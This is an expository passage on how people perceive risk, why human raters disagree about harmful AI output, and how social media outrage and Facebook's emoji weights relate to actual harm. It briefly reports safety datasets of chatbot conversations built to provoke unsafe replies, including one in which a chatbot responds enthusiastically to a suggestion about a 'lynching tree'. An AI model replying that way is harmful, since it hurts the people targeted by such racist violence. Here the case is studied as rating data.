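### Features that raise concern

If people know roughly how many deaths a hazard causes, something else must explain much of their concern. Slovic and colleagues had people rate the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily. The researchers could predict the risk ratings of students and League members almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and estimated deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' ratings.

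Sandman lists 20 components of outrage, many of them from this research. At a given death rate, people tend to be more concerned about a risk if it is:

- **Involuntary:** people did not choose to take it.
- **Controlled by others:** for example, by a company and not by the person at risk.
- **Unfair:** the people at risk are not the people who benefit.
- **Unfamiliar:** the technology or substance is exotic.
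- **Industrial:** it comes from human activity and not from nature.
- **Memorable:** people can easily recall or imagine an accident.
- **Dreaded:** it involves an outcome, such as cancer, that people especially fear.
- **Catastrophic:** it could kill many people at once.
- **Poorly understood:** experts disagree or cannot estimate it well.
- **Imposed by people they distrust:** the organisation responsible has been secretive or unresponsive.

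Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics that Slovic and colleagues measured. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. This may be why League members were relatively unconcerned about X-rays, although the technical estimate attributed 23 times as many deaths to X-rays as to nuclear power.

These characteristics tend to occur together, so ratings alone can't show which of them causes concern. In an experiment that Sandman (1995) summarises in *Hazard Versus Outrage*, about 600 adults each read one of several newspaper stories about an invented chemical spill. In some stories, the agency in charge of the clean-up was open and the neighbours were calm, and in others the agency was secretive and the neighbours were upset. This difference had a larger effect on how serious readers thought the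 spill was than a 100,000-fold difference in its severity. Adding technical detail had no effect.

The result suggests that complaints about an AI system could depend heavily on how its developer has treated people. The readers may still have been rational, since an agency that hides things gives people a reason to doubt its account of the spill, and each reader saw only one story and had no other spill to compare it with. The experiment also changed the agency's conduct and the neighbours' mood together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

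Friedman's survey shows how these features affect what people want done. He asked people which of two risks the government should spend more to reduce, and used the other scores to predict their answers. The coefficient was 0.41 for how unfair a risk is to its victims and 0.34 for how responsible the government is for reducing it, but only 0.11 for how much harm it does. Terrorism came third in spending priority. People ranked it 51st for deadliness, about the same as bicycle accidents, but second for both unfairness and government responsibility.

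The coefficient for harm may understate its influence, because Friedman's model also adjusts for worry and disaster potential, and harm could affect priorities through either. The results are correlations, and Friedman acknowledges that people may call a risk unfair to justify a policy they favour for other reasons. The results still show that a developer can't assume that people who demand action against something believe it does great damage.

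### Whether the public is mistaken

Many experts infer that the public is simply wrong about risk, and some evidence supports them. People misjudge numbers of deaths in predictable ways and are often too sure of their answers. In one experiment, 30% of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 to the false claim that homicide was more common than suicide.

Sandman and Slovic reject the broader conclusion. Sandman (1998) argues that the public defines risk more broadly than professionals do, and that this definition rightly includes fairness, control and trust. He imagines a speaker convincing an audience that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant. He predicts that the audience would still choose dioxin as the one the government should regulate. Slovic and colleagues argue that public fears of nuclear power are not irrational, partly because experts have been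 wrong before, as when they allowed people to watch atomic bomb tests at close range.

Experts are also an imperfect benchmark. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. Bostrom cites a survey in which life scientists rated nuclear power as riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk than those working as business consultants. If developers compare public objections with expert ratings, some of the disagreement may therefore depend on which experts they asked.

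Whether a feature of a risk distorts public concern depends on the feature and on what counts as harm. A memorable accident raises concern about similar accidents without making them more frequent, so concern that comes from memorability is probably a false alarm. But exposing people to a risk without their consent undermines their autonomy, which is a harm even if nobody becomes ill, and death counts don't include it. Poor scientific understanding is an intermediate case because it makes a large, undiscovered harm harder to rule out but is not itself a harm. People may also have a claim to be heard about an unfair risk even when nobody can show further injury.

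Low concern is not good evidence of safety either. Sandman describes apathy as the natural state of people facing risk, and notes that health officials struggle to persuade people to test their homes for radon or wear seat belts. A quiet, familiar danger that people accept voluntarily has few of the features that provoke complaints. A user who asks an assistant for reassuring medical advice, and gets it, similarly has little reason to complain, even if the advice is harmful.

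Sandman's advice to companies shows how concern can also fall when harm does not. He recommends that they acknowledge past misconduct, share control with the people affected and give others credit for improvements. Schmidt (2001), reporting on one of Sandman's talks, relays his view that making a risk more voluntary reduces outrage but not hazard. A developer that apologises for a fault and makes the faulty feature optional may therefore receive fewer complaints even if the fault does as much damage as before.

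## Who rates AI output as harmful, and how much raters disagree

Researchers were able to check public concern about hazards against death counts. No comparable count exists for most AI prompts and replies, so studies of harm ratings mainly compare raters with each other. These studies can show what people perceive as harmful and how much they disagree, but they can rarely show which raters are right.

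### One hundred raters and 150 prompts

Safety datasets tend to contain mostly clear cases. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, instead looked for prompts that would divide people:

1. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. One series starts with the legal steps for buying a gun and ends with a request for a guide to smuggling guns.
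2. Other models labelled the resulting 62,612 prompts with the harmful actions and effects they might lead to and the human values they involved.
3. A search algorithm picked 150 prompts that covered these labels broadly, with a target of 64% from the three middle levels of harm.

One hundred people in the US each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be if an assistant answered them helpfully and accurately. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top.

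Raters largely agreed about extreme cases. Some clearly benign prompts, included as a check, received an average rating of 7, and some clearly harmful ones averaged 92. Raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. The researchers chose prompts that were likely to divide people, so their results don't show how often raters disagree about ordinary prompts.

The raters also judged a reply they had to imagine. A real assistant might refuse a dangerous request or give a dangerous answer to an innocent one. For example, a question about the right dose of a painkiller would probably get a low harm rating, even if the assistant then gave the wrong dose.

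### What predicts a person's rating

A prompt's content predicted ratings far better than the rater's traits did. Features such as harm to children, self-harm and crime raised ratings, and all prompt features together explained 27% of the variance. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Ratings were higher among people who used social media more or had experienced more abuse online, and lower among men, liberals and more educated people. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

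People who share a political affiliation and a level of education can still judge the same prompt very differently, so these small percentages don't mean that raters agreed. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether AI models could predict a person's ratings of 50 prompts. They gave some models that person's own ratings of the other 100 prompts, and gave others the group's average ratings.

| Method of prediction | Average error, in points out of 100 |
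|---|---|
| Random scores | 38.6 |
| WildGuard, a safety model, giving only a safe or unsafe label | 40.3 |
| GPT-4.1, without any ratings | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1, with the group's average ratings | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1, with a written summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1, with the person's own ratings | 19.6 |

Using the person's own ratings instead of the group's reduced the prediction error by 23%. Some of this gain may come from learning the person's general tendency to give high or low numbers rather than their views about particular harms. A model that predicted someone's ratings perfectly would also reproduce that person's mistakes.

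### Identity and politics

Earlier research found that raters' beliefs can matter much more for some kinds of content. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords.

| What people rated | Correlation with racist beliefs | Correlation with conservatism |
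|---|---|---|
| How racist the anti-Black posts were | −0.57 | −0.44 |
| How racist the posts in African American English were | 0.09 | 0.08 (borderline significance) |
| How offensive the posts with swearwords were | Not significant | 0.17 |

Conservatives objected less than liberals to the anti-Black posts but more to the swearing, so a developer can't correct for politics by assuming one side is more lenient. Raters' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black raters rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 for white raters, and their ratings of posts in African American English did not differ significantly.

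The strongest correlation is partly due to overlap between the scale for racist beliefs and the posts being rated. The scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and some of the anti-Black posts express much the same opinion. People who agree with a post are unlikely to call it racist.

A correlation of −0.44 means politics accounts for about 19% of the variance, compared with 2.3% for all the traits in PluriHarms. But Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings of five similar posts, which removes much of the noise in single ratings, and they chose posts for which these beliefs were likely to matter. In their second study, which had 571 posts and six raters per post, people with more racist beliefs still rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but the association with politics was no longer significant.

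*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of chatbot conversations in which people had tried to provoke an unsafe reply. In the part of the dataset with the most balanced mix of ages and ethnic groups, 123 Americans each rated 350 conversations. Raters answered questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. After the researchers removed unreliable raters, 33% of the verdicts were unsafe and just over 60% were safe.

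In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) combined these ratings with others from the US and India. They found that race and gender interact, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women, so averages for women or for Asian raters can hide differences within those groups. In every ethnic group, ratings varied with how harmful experts had judged a conversation to be.

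More recent studies also find modest differences between groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Political views had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, although conservatives found the replies about 27% more emotionally aware. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections. The association between ideology and the hate speech label was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Republicans used the label more than other groups.

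Women gave higher harm or toxicity ratings than men in PluriHarms, in the study by Ali and colleagues, and for the anti-Black posts. The effect of politics varies in direction and seems to depend on what people are rating.

Ali and colleagues report that raters disagreed about 85% of the replies, but they counted any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Krippendorff's alpha is a better guide because it measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means everyone agrees. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each gender, political and ethnic group they compared. A developer who recruited only liberals, or only women, would still see a lot of disagreement.

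In one study, toxicity fell about 53% more when models trained on every individual rating than when they trained on majority labels. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, because a majority vote turns about three ratings per reply into one label.

### Carelessness, values and knowledge

Raters may disagree because some are careless, in which case a developer should discard the careless ratings. They may also disagree because they have different values, in which case the developer has to choose openly between those values. Or some raters may know more than others about who gets hurt and how, in which case the minority may be right.

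*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between task mistakes, ambiguous instructions and different values. For example, a rule against offensive language is ambiguous about whether a history lesson may quote a slur. The paper recommends quality control for mistakes, clearer rules for ambiguity, and deliberation for differences in values. Its third category includes differences that come from people's backgrounds, so it combines values with knowledge. Separating the two is useful because a developer can check whether knowledge is correct and pass it on to other raters.

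With clear instructions, two tests would help to separate the three causes.

| Cause of disagreement | When people rate the same item again | When everyone learns who could be hurt and how |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Ratings often change | Disagreement continues without a clear pattern |
| Different values | Ratings stay similar | The gap mostly remains |
| Different knowledge | Ratings stay similar | Less informed raters move towards better informed ones |

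Developers usually look for carelessness in other ways. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, then inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. This inspection is essential because a rater who recognises a harm that the others miss will also disagree unusually often. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from error.

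Asking raters to mark their evidence can help explain why they disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses posts that some raters labelled as hate speech and others as merely offensive. The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. These raters had probably noticed the same thing and judged it differently. However, overlap may also occur because a careless rater highlighted the most obvious insult, and it can't show whether raters differ in values or knowledge.

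Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's standard from their labels. They fit a simple model that predicts whether a person will call a text unsafe based on which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, it contains. If a concept reliably leads one rater but not another to object, their disagreement is probably not due to carelessness. But this method, too, doesn't show why a rater objects. One rater may object to a concept because they know of a danger, and another because they find the subject distasteful.

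Raters who belong to an affected group may know something relevant that other raters don't. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) argues that people targeted by a possibly offensive statement often disagree with the majority because of their experience or their familiarity with the statement's context. Rating panels may include few such people. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, who can have different views about ageing but are rare among online crowd workers.

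### One item, two majority labels

In one conversation from DICES, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies enthusiastically that it will be there when the person returns. Lynch mobs murdered thousands of Black Americans, many of them by hanging. Homan and colleagues report that of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters.

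The majority label is "unsafe" partly because DICES recruited Black and white raters in similar numbers. If a panel had 85 white raters and 15 Black raters, close to the mix in the larger study by Sap and colleagues, the same rates would lead about 31 white raters and 10 Black raters to call the reply unsafe. With only 41 of 100 raters objecting, the majority label would be "safe". Like the Copeland rule, the label would omit the size of the minority. It would also omit that most Black raters had objected.

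Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black raters more sensitive to lynching. The majority label discards knowledge if these raters can better predict how the reply would affect a Black reader, and it discards a difference in values if everyone expects the same effect but some care about it more. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, and the groups are small. A developer could ask the raters who objected what they expected to happen, and then show their answers to the other raters.

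### Whether raters have settled views

Some raters may have no stable view to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that researchers should establish whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. It draws on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and that they form opinions on the spot from whatever a question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. The paper also cites older psychological research which found that the order in which people see information affects their judgments, but its own analyses test repetition and wording, not order.

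In one dataset, people sometimes rated the same chatbot reply more than once. One person gave a reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This large inconsistency is weak evidence about harm ratings, because people have no particular reason to care about a greeting.

The evidence from wording is more relevant. The researchers found three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that they considered equivalent, and compared each person's ratings of the two prompts in each pair.

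| Subject of the two prompts | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average rating of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6 and 6 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48 and 49 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 80 and 65 |

One person rated one of the two reactor prompts 100 and the other 0, so a single rating can be a poor predictor of how even the same person would rate a reworded prompt.

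The best counterargument is that unstable judgments can still be informative in large numbers. If someone prefers one response in 75% of contexts, a reward model can learn that weak preference, as *Position* accepts. The results for the app prompts support this. More than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but the changes nearly cancelled out, moving the average by only one point.

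However, the average for the reactor prompts moved by 15 points, and adding raters would not remove a shift that many raters share. A developer could reduce the problem by testing several wordings of each prompt. The shift may also have been reasonable. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one reactor prompt is about how to ignore alarms while the other is about how to maximise power output, which may sound less malicious.

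The paper's other main finding is that inconsistent raters are about 13 points more lenient on average. It reports that filtering them out changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure seems to add together the results of two different filters. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts.

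The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary among random prompts. But PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and serious prompts on similar themes. A careful rater who distinguishes between them could therefore look less consistent than someone who gives every self-harm prompt a high rating. So the result doesn't show that the lenient raters were wrong.

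### Perceived harm and actual harm

The experts' labels in DICES are the closest thing in these studies to an outside check. One trust and safety expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a panel of five verified the label. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, calling 30% unsafe that the crowd had called safe and 4% safe that the crowd had called unsafe. If the experts were right, the crowd missed unsafe conversations more than seven times as often as it raised false alarms. But the experts came from the team that writes the rules for raters, so they may have been more alert to breaches of policy than to danger. Their labels are also judgments, and nobody established whether any of the conversations had hurt someone.

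The same gap makes some of the PluriHarms results hard to interpret. Other features being equal, people rated prompts as less harmful when the models linked them to psychological or social harm. Those ratings are reasonable if these harms are usually milder than physical ones, but too low if the harms are serious and just harder to imagine.

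## Outrage on social media and how platforms weighted it

The raters in those studies gave their judgments privately, at researchers' request. On social media, people object in public, other users can like and share the objection, and software determines who sees it next. A developer who finds thousands of angry posts about an AI system therefore can't use their number to measure how angry people are, let alone how much harm the system did.

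### How likes and norms increase outrage

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people express more outrage after others reward them for it. The study collected 12.7 million tweets from the histories of 7,331 Twitter users. About half had tweeted about the 2018 Senate hearings on the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh. The rest, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from an overbooked plane.

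The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage. To count as outrage, a tweet had to express anger or a similar emotion, and also blame or a wish to punish. The classifier matched the human labels 75% of the time. It agreed with a negative-sentiment classifier in only 29% of cases, so a developer who used a general sentiment score to infer outrage would largely be measuring something else.

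When a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. This estimate adjusts for how much the user tweeted, how many followers they had and how people responded to their other tweets. Brady and colleagues argue that even a small effect can add up over time and across a network. But the effect was weaker in users with a longer history of tweeting. That could mean most of the learning happens early, in which case the daily increase can't simply be multiplied by the number of days in a year.

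Users with more ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for their own ideology. They responded less to likes, perhaps because their feeds already showed them what people in their network expected. These data can't show that the network caused the outrage, since angry people may choose to follow extreme accounts.

Two experiments, each with 120 people, tested for causation. Participants joined a simulated Twitter network and scrolled through 12 tweets. For one group, nine of the 12 expressed outrage, and for the other group none did. Participants then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet on the same topic, and saw how many likes their choice received. On the first choice, before anyone had received likes, people shown the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while those shown the neutral feed favoured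 the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to 1.

In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and both groups chose them more often over time. The second experiment gave more likes to whichever kind of tweet matched the feed, and people with a neutral feed learned to post neutral tweets. The effect of likes on outrage therefore depends on which tweets the audience likes more.

The experiments show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not that they would do so as readily in ordinary life. The researchers told participants to learn the network's preferences and offered a bonus that depended on likes. Some participants may have posted outrage they didn't feel, which would make the number of angry posts even less informative. These experiments measured only what people posted, whereas the laboratory experiments on shared condemnation found a small effect on how outraged people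 said they were.

### Felt and perceived outrage

Readers also misjudge how angry writers of posts are. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* describes the method. The researchers used software to find people tweeting about American politics with high or low levels of outrage. Within 15 minutes of a tweet, they asked its author how outraged and happy they had been while writing it. Later, 650 other people read the tweets and estimated the same two feelings.

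Readers of social media posts inferred more outrage than the people who wrote them reported feeling, but they estimated happiness more accurately. Readers who spent more time on social media to learn about politics overestimated outrage more. An employee who follows public reaction to a product all day might therefore be a poor judge of how upset its users are.

Authors may have understated their anger because they were answering a researcher. They reported their happiness accurately, which makes a general tendency to understate feelings less likely, but people may be more reluctant to admit to outrage than to happiness.

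In later experiments, people who saw a feed full of tweets whose outrage readers tend to overestimate thought the whole network was more outraged and found new outraged posts more appropriate. Combined with the finding that people adjust to their network's norms, this suggests that overestimating others' anger could lead people to express more anger in their own posts.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks…"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated observations in the first three of the original paper's five studies. All the reported effects remained after Carriere corrected it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in how outraged the network seemed was 2.09 to 2.51. The reanalysis used the original participants' data, so it rules out a computing error as the source of the effects but doesn't show whether new participants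 would behave the same way.

Some outrage on social media is sincere. Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024), in *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being…*, surveyed 252 American Twitter users five times a day for a week. People reported more anger, disgust and repulsion when they had used Twitter in the previous half hour, especially if they had been looking for information. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use Twitter, so alarming news could have both upset people and sent them to the site.

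They also cite a finding that 10% of Twitter's users wrote 80% of its tweets. On average, someone in that 10% wrote 36 times as many tweets as someone in the other 90%. A thousand angry tweets may therefore come from far fewer than a thousand people, and those people talk about politics more than the typical user does.

A sudden increase in anger can still be good evidence that something happened. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on American Twitter during 2020 and drew in users not previously inclined to hostility. But the most hostile and ideologically uniform networks magnified the reaction, so the size of an increase partly depends on who was talking about the event.

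Comparisons between countries are even harder. *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies* reports a survey in which people in more unequal and less democratic countries encountered more hostility online. Status-seeking people tended to be hostile both online and face to face. If an AI system attracts more abuse in one country than in another, that may be because people there argue more aggressively about everything.

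### Posts about political opponents

Some subjects attract anger and attention whether or not a post does any harm. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted emotional words and words that referred to the poster's political opponents (the *out-group*) or allies (the *in-group*), including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist". The table shows how much each additional word of a given kind changed sharing, after adjusting for the other kinds and for the size of the account's following.

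| Kind of word | Change in shares or retweets per word |
|---|---|
| Political opponents | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral emotion | +10% |
| Political allies | +5% (not significant) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The researchers found no difference between left and right in the effect of naming opponents. The effect was larger for members of Congress (99% per word) than for news outlets (41%).

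A post can mention an opponent without being hostile. One of the most widely shared posts from liberal outlets simply announced that President Trump had been impeached, and people would probably share such news however they felt about him. But newsworthy names can't explain the whole effect, because each general label for the other side was associated with a 91% increase in sharing, slightly more than for each famous politician's name. The data are correlational and mostly come from the years before the 2020 election, when American politics was unusually polarised.

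On Facebook, each reference to opponents also roughly doubled the number of "angry" reactions. Most of these readers were probably not objecting to the post. Someone who follows a Democratic senator and reads that Republicans have blocked a bill will probably be angry with the Republicans and may share the post for that reason. The angry reaction then expresses agreement with the post, although it looks like disapproval. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply is less ambiguous, but an angry comment on a reply about a politician may be directed at the politician.

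More recent work suggests that outrage also appeals to audiences outside the United States and in video. Park, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, studied 397,897 videos that 7 Korean and 16 American news channels posted on YouTube in 2024. They trained classifiers to recognise moral emotions from each video's title and thumbnail. In both countries, videos that condemned someone's morality had more views, likes and comments. The association was strongest for comments, which take the most effort, and condemnation was the only moral emotion associated with more likes and more comments.

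The labels were less certain for the American videos, where Krippendorff's alpha for the human annotators was 0.53, compared with 0.75 for the Korean videos. Channels may also use condemning titles for stories that would have attracted attention anyway. Even so, a platform that ranks posts by how many people comment on them will probably promote condemnation without anyone intending it.

### Facebook's weights for emoji reactions

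In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to its "like" button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, its ranking formula counted each of them as five likes, so anger counted in a post's favour. Facebook reasoned that using an emoji took an extra step and so signalled a stronger emotional response than a like. It also wanted people to post and talk to each other more, and reactions seemed to encourage this. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), an article in *The Washington Post*, traces the later changes to the formula through documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from the company.

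The table shows how the weights would affect two imaginary posts. Post A gets 1,000 likes and 50 "love" reactions, and post B gets 300 likes and 300 "angry" reactions.

| Period | Weight of "love" | Weight of "angry" | Points for post A | Points for post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 1,250 | 1,800 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| First cut in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1,075 | 750 |
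| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 1,100 | 300 |

Facebook's real formula predicted how each user would respond to a post and combined thousands of signals into one score. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business article by Metz, lists other weights from early 2018, when Facebook introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions". A substantial comment was worth 30 points, and the system reduced the points for interactions between people who were not close, multiplying them by 0.3 for strangers. Before that adjustment, ten long, furious comments were worth as much as 60 angry reactions, so changing the weight of the angry emoji could remove only part of the reward for provoking anger.

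Facebook based the new metric on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and on experiments testing how likes and comments affected the number of posts people wrote. But a researcher quoted by Metz notes that the document describing this work doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments. A reply could therefore score highly as a meaningful interaction even if it was an insult.

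### How publishers and parties responded

Once anger increased a post's reach, people who wanted an audience had a reason to provoke it. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Facebook's researchers found publishers and political parties shifting towards outrage and sensationalism. An internal memo from November 2018 found that links to the news site BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative. The memo also examined 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

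Metz also describes an internal note from April 2019 about political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change in ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks on rivals. Still, their account fits the memo's findings about publishers, and the formula gave both groups a reason to act as described.

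Once a platform rewards posts for drawing angry reactions, anger may still indicate that a post describes something upsetting, but it could also indicate that the author has learned how to upset people. If authors start provoking anger with harmless posts as well as harmful ones, the likelihood ratio falls and anger becomes weaker evidence of harm.

### What angry reactions revealed about posts

Angry reactions still gave some information about the content. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that they were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. "Haha" and "wow" reactions were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. Although "haha" can express mockery, the pattern suggests that several kinds of strong reaction, not only anger, were warning signs.

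Merrill and Oremus don't report how much more frequent the angry reactions were, so no one can calculate a likelihood ratio from their article. Suppose 2% of political posts contained misinformation, and a mostly angry response was five times as common for these posts as for the rest. Such a response would raise the probability of misinformation from 2% to about 9%, which would be a good reason to check a post but not to assume it was false.

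The categories are also only indirect evidence of harm. A false health claim harms people if they believe it or act on it, and the readers who reacted angrily may not have believed it. Or they may have believed it and used the same emoji because they were angry at the doctors it accused. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once added to the confusion by telling a user who wanted to express dislike to use the angry face, although this would lead Facebook to show more posts of that kind.

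A post that provoked anger got more points in Facebook's ranking and reached more people, who could then react angrily too. A raw count of angry reactions therefore partly reflected Facebook's decision to promote the post.

### What happened when anger stopped counting

Facebook employees proposed lower weights for some emojis in July 2019, but the company kept all the weights equal. A staffer later explained that Facebook had chosen to be cautious and avoid distinguishing between emotions. Further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of every emoji to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Public relations also influenced the decision. Metz quotes a document in which the team discussed whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

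After Facebook cut the anger reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. We would expect these results if the reward for anger had been spreading harmful posts, and they suggest that Facebook could have removed that reward earlier with little loss of user activity.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the change to the angry emoji. Facebook raised the weight of "love" at the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the reductions. In the imaginary example, post A overtook post B when Facebook cut the weight of all the emojis to 1.5, before it singled out anger.

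Other attempts to reduce harmful content did lower engagement. Rathje and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that posts Facebook's users had rated "bad for the world" got more engagement than others. When Facebook tested showing these posts less, engagement fell, and the company didn't adopt the change. Facebook had asked users directly what they thought of the posts but still had a financial reason to set their answers aside.

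### Was "love" the bigger influence?

Critics thought the *Post*'s headline made Facebook look worse than the facts did. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that readers could easily miss that all five emojis had the same weight and conclude that Facebook had deliberately singled out anger for promotion. The Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted.

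Facebook's formula rewarded strong emotion in general, and most of that emotion was affectionate. A document from 2020 records weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" reactions. With equal weights, "love" contributed about 26 times as many points as "angry" across Facebook.

But a total for all of Facebook includes reactions to birthdays, weddings and new babies, so it is a poor guide to political posts. On the Facebook pages that Rathje and colleagues studied, "angry" was the most common emoji reaction for liberal news outlets, conservative news outlets and Democrats in Congress. "Love" was slightly ahead only for Republicans in Congress. Giving every emoji reaction the same weight can therefore have very different effects in different parts of a platform. It mostly promoted affection among friends but promoted anger in politics, where the company's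 researchers were finding misinformation.

Techdirt also argues that the *Post* buried how quickly Facebook had recognised the problem. It says Facebook cut the weight of only the angry emoji in 2018. According to Merrill and Oremus, that cut applied equally to all the emojis, and the angry emoji first got a lower weight than "love" in September 2020. An employee had warned about three years earlier that the weights might favour controversial posts.

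The documents themselves also call for caution. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff explains that many of them are posts and comments from an internal message board where anyone could write about anything. Some of the people posting knew little about the subject and had no role in the decisions. This is a good reason to discount the more colourful remarks, but a weaker reason to doubt the data scientists' findings. It is hardly a reason to doubt the final weight, since a Facebook spokesperson confirmed that "angry" still counted for zero.

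### Turning the reward into a penalty

A platform that treats anger as a sign of harmful content might show posts that make people angry to fewer users. In April 2019, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that received a disproportionate number of angry reactions, while each of those reactions still counted as four likes. The documents don't make clear where Facebook used this demotion or what effect it had.

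Demotion didn't work well on posts with very high scores. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which was enough for an average post with a score of a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. Even when halved, a score that high was enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

An effective penalty on posts that make people angry would create a different problem by hiding some evidence of real harm. Some Facebook employees argued that such posts may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The footage of the United Airlines passenger, which provoked outrage on Twitter, showed a man being injured. People were angry about what the video showed, not at the person who posted it, so hiding the post would have hidden evidence of the injury.

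## Flagging by partisans and agreement across parties

Facebook inferred what people thought of a post from their emoji reactions. The volunteers who write Community Notes on Twitter (now X) flag posts they consider misleading. Many of them mainly flag posts by their political opponents. When one party's posts attract more flags, that party may be misleading people more often, its opponents may be quicker to object, or both.

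### What a count of flags leaves open

Suppose parties A and B each publish 10,000 posts, and volunteers flag 200 posts by A and 100 by B. At least three situations would produce these numbers.

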